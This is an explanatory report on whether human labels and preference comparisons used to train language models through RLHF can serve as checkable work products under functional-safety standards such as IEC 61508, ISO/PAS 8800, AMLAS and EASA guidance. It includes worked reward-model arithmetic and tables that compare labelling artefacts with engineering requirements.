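# Human annotation and preference data as verifiable lifecycle artifacts

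## What are human labels and preference data, and what does verifying them mean?

In human annotation, people label data so that a machine-learning system can learn from the labels. An annotator may outline the pedestrians in a photograph, mark a comment as abusive, or write the answer that a chatbot should have given. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text without human labels. Developers mostly use human labels afterwards, to train the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing the text. These labels are a small share of the training data, but they contain much of the information about what the developer considers a good answer.

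Engineers who build railway signals or airbag controllers must produce documents at each stage of development, and someone else checks those documents against stated requirements. Whether the products of human labelling can serve as such documents for a language model depends on what happens to a label after an annotator gives it, and on what engineers count as a check.

### Demonstrations and preference comparisons

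After pretraining, developers use two kinds of human data. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on these pairs so that it learns to predict the answer from the prompt. A preference comparison is less work for the annotator, who reads two or more model responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Preference data is a collection of these records.

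One practical reason to use comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. Comparisons can also be used where nobody can define the target. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the accompanying course, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". A mathematical answer is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its tests, but no such standard settles which of two poems is better.

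A demonstration does not depend on the model that will learn from it, so a developer can commission it at any time. Comparisons, however, work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, because each family of models has its own patterns of writing. A preference dataset is therefore tied to a particular stage of a model's development, and anyone checking it later would need a record of the model version. AI models now supply many of the comparisons, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that build them.

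### One prompt, from the annotator's screen to the trained model

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is three plain sentences about sunlight bouncing off the air. Response B is two paragraphs long, more exact, and uses the word "wavelength". Both are true. An annotator following a written labelling guideline compares them side by side and marks a preference on a scale. A common scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points with no midpoint, so the annotator had to favour one response. The annotator may also be able to add notes or rate the whole conversation.

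Lambert reports that developers reduce a rating such as "A is slightly better" to a binary signal before training on it, even when the scale has eight points. The resulting record contains only the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It omits how strongly the annotator preferred A and whether the reason was its brevity or its vocabulary.

The next step turns many such records into a score. A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To fit it, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

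P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The reward gap, r(A) − r(B), is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer A. If they prefer A 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33, and the gap is ln 2.33, or about 0.85. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

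The reward model is usually trained on one choice per pair, without the 70% figure. Training penalises it by −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the model scores A 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is 0.36 when the annotator chose A and 1.20 when the annotator chose B. Over many similar pairs that split 70 to 30 in favour of A, the average penalty is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher, so training pushes the difference towards that value.

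Three features of the formula affect how the scores can be used as evidence. First, only the difference between two rewards counts. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a reward of 3.1 does not by itself mean that a response is acceptable. Second, the formula assumes that preferences line up on a single scale. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third response C 70% of the time, the reward gaps add up to about 1.69, and A has to beat C about 84% of the time. Human choices need not follow this rule. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can run in a circle when the material is complex. Third, the fitted gap is the same whether seven annotators in ten always want the short answer or every annotator wants it seven times in ten.

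In the last step, the language model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the comparisons used to train the reward model mostly resemble the one about the sky, the language model will tend to give short, plain answers, even to prompts that no annotator saw. The developer may want this in general, but it may also affect answers to questions about drug interactions, which may need more detail. The reward model's score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the annotators' habits and the design of their screen, and these influences can't be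 separated using the score alone.

### What safety engineers mean by a check

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electrical, electronic or programmable system working correctly. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant is one example. The standard organises the work as a safety lifecycle, a sequence of phases from concept to decommissioning. exida, a functional safety consultancy, counts a nominal sixteen steps, grouped into analysis, realisation and operation.

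Each phase uses the output of the one before it. Hazard and risk analysis starts with a description of the system and its surroundings and produces a list of what could go wrong. The next phase turns that list into overall safety requirements, and a later one assigns those requirements to specific equipment. Automation World's *Safety*, an article on the related standard for the process industries, describes planning a lifecycle as defining it "in terms of inputs, outputs and verification activities". Checking each output matters because the next phase takes it as given. An undetected error in hazard analysis can become a missing requirement, which later tests against the requirements won't catch.

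Who does the checking also matters. The draft third edition of the standard's general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds an annex setting minimum levels of independence for the people who carry out verification, validation, audit and assessment. The second edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

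The term "work product" comes from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an adaptation of IEC 61508 that car makers follow. It means a document or dataset that a lifecycle stage must produce and that someone can review against requirements. The standard also defines a baseline as an approved set of work products that is under configuration management and serves as the basis for further development. A work product therefore has a version and an approval, and nobody may edit it afterwards without recording the change.

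The term "work product" covers more than designs and code. Eclipse S-CORE's *Workproducts*, a list from an open-source automotive software project, includes training paths as evidence of staff competence. It also includes a quality report, which must identify the data's source, when it was collected, and which criteria applied. The project's safety case, the overall argument that the system is safe, draws its evidence from such work products. Eclipse S-CORE also requires a confirmation review for the most important ones, and even a signed and complete document can fail if the reviewer decides it doesn't give "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to safety.

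Engineers separate two kinds of confirmation. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. In IEC 61508 this happens phase by phase: given the inputs to a phase, do the outputs meet the requirements for that phase? Validation confirms, again with objective evidence, that the result is fit for its intended use. (Machine-learning developers also speak of "validation" when they evaluate a model repeatedly during training in order to tune it, which is something else.)

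The distinction between verification and validation is not entirely clear, because it depends on what "requirements" means in the standards' definitions. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes those definitions and points out that if the word means the written specification, engineers have no term for a system that meets its specification but not the need. IEC 61508 does little to help, since its own note on validation refers back to the safety requirements specification.

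Labels can follow a guideline and still teach the model the wrong behavior, a case that is familiar in labelling but has no name. Suppose the guideline reads "prefer the more complete explanation", and annotators choose Response B, the long one, which explains wavelengths to a child. An inspector who compares their choices with the guideline finds no errors, so the labels pass verification, and the model learns to give children explanations that are too technical for them.

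Labels raise a further difficulty that ordinary documents do not, because they are both an output of the data stage and something close to a specification for the training stage. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for gathering safety evidence about learned models, observes that the training data "encode the requirements" that the developer wants the model to embody. If the labels are systematically wrong, a test set labelled by the same people under the same guideline will be wrong in the same way, and the model will pass. This is one reason to value the separate verification dataset that the survey describes, which an independent team can use. The dataset helps only to the extent that its labels do not share the fault.

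The same survey divides the desirable properties of a dataset into relevance to the intended use, which is checked by validation, and completeness, balance and accuracy, which are checked by verification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) has since set out a full dataset lifecycle for driving, with separate stages for verification against the specification and validation under realistic conditions. The lifecycle follows ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle document on AI safety and one of several standards that now set requirements for data.

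### Five candidate work products and three tests

A labelling project produces at least five things that might count as work products. The first is the labelling guideline, which explains which label to give and how to decide hard cases. There is usually also some record of the annotators' qualifications. An agreement report shows how often different annotators gave the same item the same label, normally with a correction for chance. A quality-control log records the checks made during the work, such as testing annotators on gold items, whose labels someone settled in advance. The last is the labelled dataset itself.

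Three questions determine whether each of these is useful to a safety engineer: is there a requirement to check it against, can someone independent repeat the check and get the same result, and does passing the check bear on safety? The last question is easy to forget, because a document can repeatably meet a requirement that has nothing to do with any harm the model could cause.

| Work product | Requirement to check it against | How someone independent could repeat the check | What passing has to do with safety |
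|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling guideline | The developer's statement of how the model should behave | Compare the two documents; give the guideline to new annotators and see whether they can apply it | A dangerous case that the guideline omits is left to each annotator's guess |
| Annotator qualification record | Stated skills and a pass mark | Inspect the records or set the test again | Depends on whether the test covers the skills that risky items call for |
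| Agreement report | A minimum level, fixed before the work began | Recalculate from the raw labels; label a sample afresh | Annotators can agree on a harmful answer |
| Quality-control log | A sampling rate, gold items and rules for rejecting work | Inspect a sample of accepted and rejected items | Depends on whether the checks catch harmful errors or only careless ones |
| Labelled dataset | The guideline, with targets for coverage and error rate | Relabel a random sample | The most direct link, since the model learns from these labels |

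Preference data is hard to verify because it is unclear what requirement, if any, a preference label must meet. Photograph labels can be ambiguous too. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and they list consistency between human labellers as an open problem. But a rule such as "count as a cyclist" can settle that case, and each label is then right or wrong. It is hard to say what the corresponding rule would be for a preference between two answers. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both responses may be correct or both wrong. A record that A beat B therefore contains no claim about A itself that an inspector could check against a standard.

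Some preference data avoids this difficulty because it rests on an explicit requirement that anyone can check again. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For a prompt such as "describe the ocean in lowercase letters only", a few lines of code can check which response follows the instruction. Demonstrations fall in between because a reviewer can look for factual errors or forbidden content in a written answer, but many other answers might have served as well.

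Annotation guidelines can make some of the remaining comparisons checkable. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it gave its labellers pages of instructions on ranking responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A rule such as "for a child, prefer the answer without technical terms" would make the choice of Response A checkable. Guidelines may be enough for prohibitions, since a reviewer can often tell whether a response gives instructions for making a weapon. But developers collect preferences largely because they cannot write down in full what they want, so annotators use their own judgement in cases the rules do not cover. An inspector can check whether a second annotator would make the same choice in those cases, but this measures repeatability, not whether either choice was correct or whether a correct choice exists.

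The way developers buy this data reflects the gap. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The buyer hopes that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. That is a sensible test for a company that wants a better model, but it resembles validation more than verification. It shows that the data helps raise the scores the team tracks, and a batch can pass without anyone checking its labels against a written requirement.

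## What do existing standards require of labelled data?

Several standards and guidance documents already treat labelled data as an output that a developer must specify, produce and check. Most of their worked examples involve road images or medical scans, but the documents are still useful for judging preference data because some set rules for labels that an outsider can check.

### What a labelling process leaves behind

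ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 standard on the lifecycle of AI systems, builds on existing software lifecycle standards. It adds a process for acquiring knowledge and another for engineering data. Labelling draws on both, because a developer has to put an expert's judgement into words before annotators can apply it to thousands of items.

Part 4 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality has a clause on labelling. In the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the headings of clause 8 cover labelling specifications, participants' roles, tools, task setup and assignment, process control, quality checks on the results, and revision. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in July 2024, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in May 2025.

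The draft also lists "data quality work products" as an outcome, with measurement results, failure reports and the methods applied to improve or augment the data as examples. Other outcomes in the list are a data quality plan, requirements with measures and targets, and an approval to use the data. With all of these, an inspector could trace a batch of labels from the target, through the measurement and any failure, to the decision to train on it.

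The obligation is weaker than the list suggests. The draft introduces these outcomes with "can include". The series puts its requirements in Part 3, and Part 4 describes a process that an organisation can use to meet them. ISO/IEC also defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's requirements for a specified context", so each organisation sets its own requirements. For example, a company that requires only that one annotator look briefly at each pair of responses meets that requirement if its records show that one did.

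### From a hazard to a rule about labels

Safety standards start from what could go wrong, which gives them a reason for choosing one requirement over another. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements on products or processes. The standard instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument that its AI is safe.

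Clause 11 applies this approach to data. It covers a dataset's safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and ends with a section on work products. Safety analysis takes up about six pages and verification about one.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe several ways to carry out that analysis. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. Applying "no" might reveal that it contains no pedestrians at night. The method does not depend on the data being images, so it would also work on preference data. Engineers might find that no comparisons include a user describing chest pain, that languages other than English have less coverage, or that annotators make the wrong choice whenever a false answer sounds confident. Each finding could become a dataset requirement, though the method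 is laborious and relies on expert judgement.

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). Engineers can trace from safety requirements to data to find any requirement with no data behind it, and from data back to safety requirements to see what a change to the labels might put at risk.

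*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), shows how to derive data requirements from what a vehicle must do. When the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Engineers turn this into a requirement on the model, such as locating every pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position. From that, they set requirements on the data, including one on how annotators mark a pedestrian's position.

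AMLAS gives each document and dataset in its data stage a letter from L to T. The right-hand column below is an illustration for preference data and is not part of AMLAS.

| Artefact | What it contains | A possible counterpart for preference data |
|---|---|---|
| L: data requirements | The relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance that the data must have | Topics, languages and risky situations to cover; the rule for choosing a response |
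| M: justification report | Why data that meet L make a safe model possible | Why comparisons of this kind should teach the model to avoid stated harms |
| N: development data | Data for creating the model | Comparisons for fitting the reward model |
| O: internal test data | Data for the developers' own tests | Comparisons that the developers hold back from training |
| P: verification data | Data that the developers do not see, gathered to make the model fail | Comparisons that a separate team collects on difficult prompts |
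| Q: data generation log | Decisions made while collecting, processing and augmenting the data | Versions of the guideline and the model; reasons for discarding batches |
| R: argument pattern | A template for the argument about the data | The same template |
| S: validation results | The check of the datasets against L, with a justification for each gap | Coverage counts and the results of relabelling |
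| T: data argument | The completed template | The developer's case that the comparisons are good enough |

The top claim in the argument is that the data are sufficient. To support it, the developer uses M as evidence that the requirements in L are adequate, and S, read alongside the log, as evidence that the datasets meet them. The developer argues this separately for each kind of requirement, such as accuracy or balance. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that the data must be good enough to make a safe model possible, not that data alone can guarantee one.

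AMLAS calls the check against L "validation", although it is verification under the definitions in the previous section. Fitness for use comes up mainly in M, where the developer has to explain why labels of this kind should lead to a safe model. M would probably be the hardest document to write for preference data, because the developer would have to show, for instance, that rewarding the more helpful response does not also teach the model to help with dangerous requests.

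### Who checks the labels

AMLAS requires the developer to consider how far the labels represent the truth about each sample. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence. For a system that finds bush fires in satellite images, the developer might require at least three people to agree on every label, have an expert review a random sample, and use several data sources so that an error in one sensor does not affect the whole dataset.

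The team that gathers the verification data needs a different mindset from the developers, because its job is to find realistic ways for the model to fail. It hides the data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to avoid those particular failures without fixing the wider fault.

How experts settle disagreements can matter as much as how many experts there are. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists produced labels first by majority vote and then by adjudication. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels than with the majority-vote labels. A requirement such as "95% of labels shall be correct" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the procedure for deciding which label is correct. Yet AMLAS mentions a documented process for consistent labelling only in an explanatory note, and its notes are not mandatory.

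In aviation, the main responsibility falls on the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Under objective DM-02-SL, the applicant should ensure that the labelled data meet data quality requirements it has already written down. The applicant also creates, refines and reviews annotation requirements, which annotators must follow for every data point.

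An applicant may buy labels from a supplier, but it still sets the quality the supplier has to reach. In the preference-data contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer looks mainly for an improvement in the model. Under DM-02-SL, improvement alone would not be enough, because the applicant would also have to compare the labels with the written requirements. EASA allows automated annotation as well, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on confidence in software tools.

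EASA identifies manual annotation as a particular source of error and calls for special attention to labels that serve as the "ground truth". It also calls for an unambiguous trail from each dataset back to its source, in which every operation is reproducible. Reproducibility is straightforward for a script that crops images but less clear for a human judgement, since the same annotator may choose differently a week later. The nearest equivalent is probably to give the same items to another annotator with the same guideline and record how often the choices differ.

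EASA's guidance for safety-related applications is that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the answers, but it would not reveal a mistake that the same annotators made in all three sets.

### Two driving requirements that an inspector can check

Under the AMLAS rule for marking pedestrians, annotators record the position of each pedestrian "as their extremity closest to the roadway". Without this rule, one annotator might mark the middle of the body and another an outstretched hand. Those two points can be more than half a metre apart, so the difference between annotators could exceed the 50 cm tolerance even if the model made no error. The extremity closest to the roadway is also the part of the body that a passing car would probably reach first.

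An inspector can check this without knowing what the annotator was thinking, because a second person can open the same image, mark the extremity and measure the distance between the two marks. Some cases remain open, such as whether an umbrella counts as part of the pedestrian, or where to put the mark when a parked van hides an arm. Adding a sentence to the guideline can settle each one.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example that requires only counting. The training and validation datasets for a road-scene model must contain at least 10,000 images, and every image must be fully annotated. The test is:

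Pass if total images ≥ 10,000 and annotated images = total images. Otherwise fail.

A dataset of 11,000 fully annotated images passes, and one of 9,000 fails because it is too small. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails, and the developer can see from the result that 1,500 images missed the annotation step. A short program can run this test, and anyone who repeats it will get the same answer.

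Passing reveals little about the labels, however. A set of 10,000 images would pass even if every pedestrian were labelled as a lamp post. A developer could also turn some failures into passes by deleting images. If annotators had labelled 10,500 of the 11,000 images, deleting the other 500 would satisfy the requirement, even though those 500 might be the crowded or badly lit scenes that annotators had put off. The generation log in AMLAS would help because it records such decisions.

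Counting alone is not enough in another of the paper's examples. Pedestrians in the dataset may be at most 70% hidden, so a recorded value of 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. But a recorded 70.0% also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly. No program can detect this error from the recorded number, so someone has to remeasure it from the image.

### Writing a requirement for "the more helpful response"

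A developer who wants equally checkable requirements for preference data can reuse the counting requirement almost word for word: "The dataset shall contain at least 10,000 comparisons, each with a recorded choice." A dataset with choices for 9,500 of its 11,000 pairs would again fail, and an inspector would learn just as little about whether the choices are right.

The rule for the individual label is much harder to write. "Annotators shall choose the more helpful response" has the same form as the pedestrian rule, but it specifies nothing in the two texts that an inspector can locate and measure. The inspector can only make their own choice and check whether it matches the annotator's.

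The developer could try to define helpfulness in observable terms:

"Choose the response that carries out more of the instructions in the prompt. If they are equal, choose the one with fewer factual errors. If they are still equal, choose the shorter one."

An inspector can check most of this. For the question about the blue sky, the rule selects the three plain sentences, if both responses count as explanations for a ten-year-old. But a user might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Both responses answer correctly, but the longer one adds that some combinations can damage the kidneys. The rule selects the shorter response, and the inspector finds nothing wrong with the label. An exception for safety warnings would fix this case, but the rule would then have to specify which warnings matter, because a model that adds one to every answer is not very helpful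 either.

The developer could instead leave helpfulness undefined and require annotators to agree, as in the bush-fire example. Suppose three annotators judge each pair separately, and a majority must choose the same response. With only two responses and no option to call a tie, there is always a majority, so no pair can fail.

Requiring all three to agree causes the opposite problem. Suppose that annotators picked at random prefer A to B 70% of the time, as in the earlier example. The probability that three of them agree is

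0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37

Nearly two-thirds of such pairs would fail, although nobody had made a mistake. If the developer discarded the failures, the dataset would meet the stricter requirement but reflect people's preferences less accurately. A would be the chosen response in 0.343 / 0.37, or about 93%, of the remaining pairs. A reward model fitted to those pairs would learn a reward gap of about 2.5, three times the 0.85 that matches the annotators' actual preferences.

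The checkable requirements a developer can write are mostly about procedure. They can specify the guideline version, the number of annotators for each pair, how the developer selects annotators, the share of pairs that receive a second independent choice, and what happens when the choices differ. An inspector can confirm all of this from good records.

The pedestrian rule also has a 50 cm tolerance, which comes from what the vehicle must do to be safe. Helpfulness in general has no obvious equivalent, since no particular hazard determines how often an annotator may pick the less helpful answer. Narrower requirements look more promising. For example, a developer that has identified wrong medicine doses as a hazard could require that annotators prefer a response with a wrong dose in at most one in a thousand comparisons on that subject, and have pharmacists check. This requirement is based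 on a specific hazard, and experts can identify wrong labels, but it covers only a small part of what the model learns from preferences.

### How far the standards reach RLHF

RLHF combines supervised learning and reinforcement learning, which the standards often treat separately. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and fitting a reward model to labelled comparisons are both supervised learning in form. The reinforcement learning step that follows uses no further human labels.

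Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) say the data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, the clauses could cover demonstrations and preference comparisons, though only for AI in a vehicle's safety-related functions, and they would not cover the reinforcement learning step. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, but Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its guidance may also be useful for reinforcement learning, particularly on safety requirements and data management.

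ISO/IEC 5259-4 applies to organisations of any type or size. Its clause 11 covers reinforcement learning but was probably not written with human preferences in mind. In the final draft, labelling has its own headings under the general process for machine learning, but the only headings on preparing reinforcement learning data are "general process" and "data recording". That fits ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and the developer records its actions and rewards. The scope of the published edition gives this reading some support. It covers data labelling in general, but its list of the kinds of learning mentions labelling only for supervised learning and has a separate entry for reinforcement learning. A developer using RLHF would do better to apply clause 8 to the comparisons and clause 11 only to the training run that follows.

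EASA's Issue 02 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and for unsupervised learning it requires labels only for the test set. EASA classes large language models as hybrid AI, which it left for later issues. It has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which EASA says adds reinforcement learning, among other techniques.

Issue 02 is not binding, but EASA has started to write rules. It published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular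 areas of aviation. EASA's summary mentions no change to DM-02-SL. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA still counts controls on labelling as part of the evidence that an AI system performs safely.

Outside cars and aircraft, the main document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risk factors and available methods. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements but is still in development. The committee draft of Part 3, on examples of application, closed for comment on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project entry.

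TS 22440 may be more relevant to RLHF than the driving standards are because of its scope. BSI, the British standards body, says the planned text applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design, develop or verify safety functions, according to its entry in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. A language model that helps to write the shutdown logic for a chemical plant would fall under the last of these uses. The plant's engineers might then need evidence about how the model learned to prefer one answer to another, even though the model doesn't control the plant directly.

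## Can labelling guidelines serve as a specification?

The standards mostly leave developers to decide what requirements their labels must meet. Developers record those decisions in the labelling guideline, which is usually all an inspector has for checking whether a label is correct. That check is of little use if the guideline would fail as a requirements document.

### Reading a guideline as a set of requirements

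Engineers expect a requirement to be unambiguous, so that readers interpret it the same way, and testable, so that someone can show whether a product meets it. The whole set should be consistent, with no conflicting requirements, and complete enough to cover the cases that will come up. Each requirement also has a version, and in safety work it traces back to a hazard.

The instruction "prefer the more helpful response unless it is harmful" does badly on most of these. Annotators will disagree about what counts as harmful, and the instruction doesn't cover pairs where both responses are harmful. An inspector can't test the instruction or tell which hazard the exception is meant to control.

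Ambiguity is partly measurable. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, pair a rule with realistic cases and ask a varied group of raters two questions about each case: does the rule permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater who thinks the rule permits the case scores 1, one who thinks it prohibits the case scores 0, and one who answers "no" to both questions scores 0.5. If x is the average score for a case, the disagreement on that case is

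d = 4x(1 − x)

and the rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases. If seven raters in ten think the rule permits a response and three think it prohibits it, d is 0.84. If the split is nine to one, d falls to 0.36. The maximum of 1 can arise in two ways. Raters may split evenly, which suggests unclear wording, or they may all find that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the case, which suggests a missing rule. Dong and colleagues treat the scores as relative, so a developer could use them to compare two drafts of a guideline on the same cases but not to set a universal pass mark.

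Each label must be traceable to a rule, and each rule to a hazard. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators do not normally record which part of the guideline they relied on, so the link from label to rule is lost once they move to the next item. It proposes storing the relevant guideline entries with each label. For preference data, this would mean adding one field beside the chosen response. A developer who later changed a rule could then find every comparison that had depended on it.

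### When a label can be wrong

All of this assumes that annotators are applying a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guideline, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own beliefs. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

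A prescriptive label can be wrong because the guideline supplies an answer that does not depend on the annotator's opinion. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate, and the developer can find out which. A descriptive label records the annotator's opinion. The annotator may still misread the post or press the wrong button, but an inspector can't distinguish such a mistake from a sincere minority view. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement on descriptive labels can at best show how subjective the task is, and can't measure the dataset's quality.

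An experiment compared asking annotators for their personal view with asking them to apply criteria. It used 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators in three groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

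| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group is the most useful for judging preference data. Its members were asked a question that referred to criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal views did, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. A developer that asks for "the more helpful response" and adds a sentence defining helpfulness may think it is collecting prescriptive labels when it is collecting opinions.

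### Defects in published guidelines

Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, examined the instructions that researchers give to people who rate machine-written text. Of 3,233 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022, 677 involved human evaluation, and only 202 of those (30%) had released their guidelines. These papers contained 227 guidelines, averaging about 250 words each. Two trained students checked each guideline for defects, and a third student settled disagreements. They found at least one defect in 77% of the guidelines.

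Ruan and colleagues sort the defects into seven named kinds and an eighth for everything else. The examples below are theirs, and the last column compares each kind with the engineering criteria.

| Defect | Example | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | "Factual consistency" without explaining whether facts from outside the source text count | Unambiguous |
| Unclear rating | "Rate the quality of the website", with no scale or standard | Testable |
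| Edge cases | A list of error types with no instruction for an error that fits none of them | Complete |
| Prior knowledge | Annotators must judge programming principles that nobody explains to them | Complete, for these readers |
| Unconscious bias | "How many points do you think system A is higher than system B?" | None directly |
| Inflexible instructions | One score for a website that must combine nine aspects of its design | None directly |
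| Ethical issues | Rating people's social media comments without removing their identities | None directly |

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common defects. The seven named kinds of defect and the engineering criteria only partly overlap. Some defects fall outside the criteria because they depend on annotators being people, who can be led or overloaded by a question. None of the seven kinds covers rules that contradict each other, missing version numbers or rules with no link to a hazard, so a guideline could pass this review and still be a poor safety document. The study also didn't test how many wrong ratings the defects caused, and its guidelines were for evaluating systems, so the 77% may not hold for the longer, mostly unpublished guidelines that companies use for training data. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model for legal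 and other professional work, includes the list of defects in its process for writing expert annotation guidelines.

One guideline in the collection contains a firm rule that depends on undefined terms. Crowdworkers had to choose the better of two image captions, where "better" meant more descriptive or more figurative in "your subjective judgement". An irrelevant caption could win only if both were irrelevant. This rule clearly ranks relevance above style, but each annotator also had to judge what was relevant.

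### Ranking helpfulness against harmlessness

Guidelines for rating chatbot answers also need to rank their criteria, because the answer that is most helpful to the user may also be the most harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a request for phishing emails. A security company might use the emails to train a filter, but a scammer might send them.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, outrank anything a user or developer asks for, so a model should refuse to help make a bomb however useful the answer would be. Defaults rank below hard rules, and users can change them. For example, a model should generally write a mocking "roast" if a user asks for one,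 despite a default against abuse.

An annotator comparing two responses could apply this in two steps, first rejecting any response that breaks a hard rule, however helpful it is, and then choosing whichever remaining response better serves the request. The ranking doesn't help annotators decide whether a borderline response breaks a hard rule, which is why the phishing emails are difficult.

OpenAI compiled the first version of the Model Spec from documentation it already used, and now describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI says the Spec's main audience is people rather than the model. A developer could therefore give the text to human annotators, or to a model acting as a judge, and ask whether a response complies.

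As a requirements document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* is strongest on versioning. Its editions carry dates, such as 27 October for *Model Spec* (2025), and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a public repository for the source text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes made on 18 August 2026, which include clearer guidance on handling false premises. A response that complied in July might not comply in September, so an inspector needs to know which edition an annotator used.

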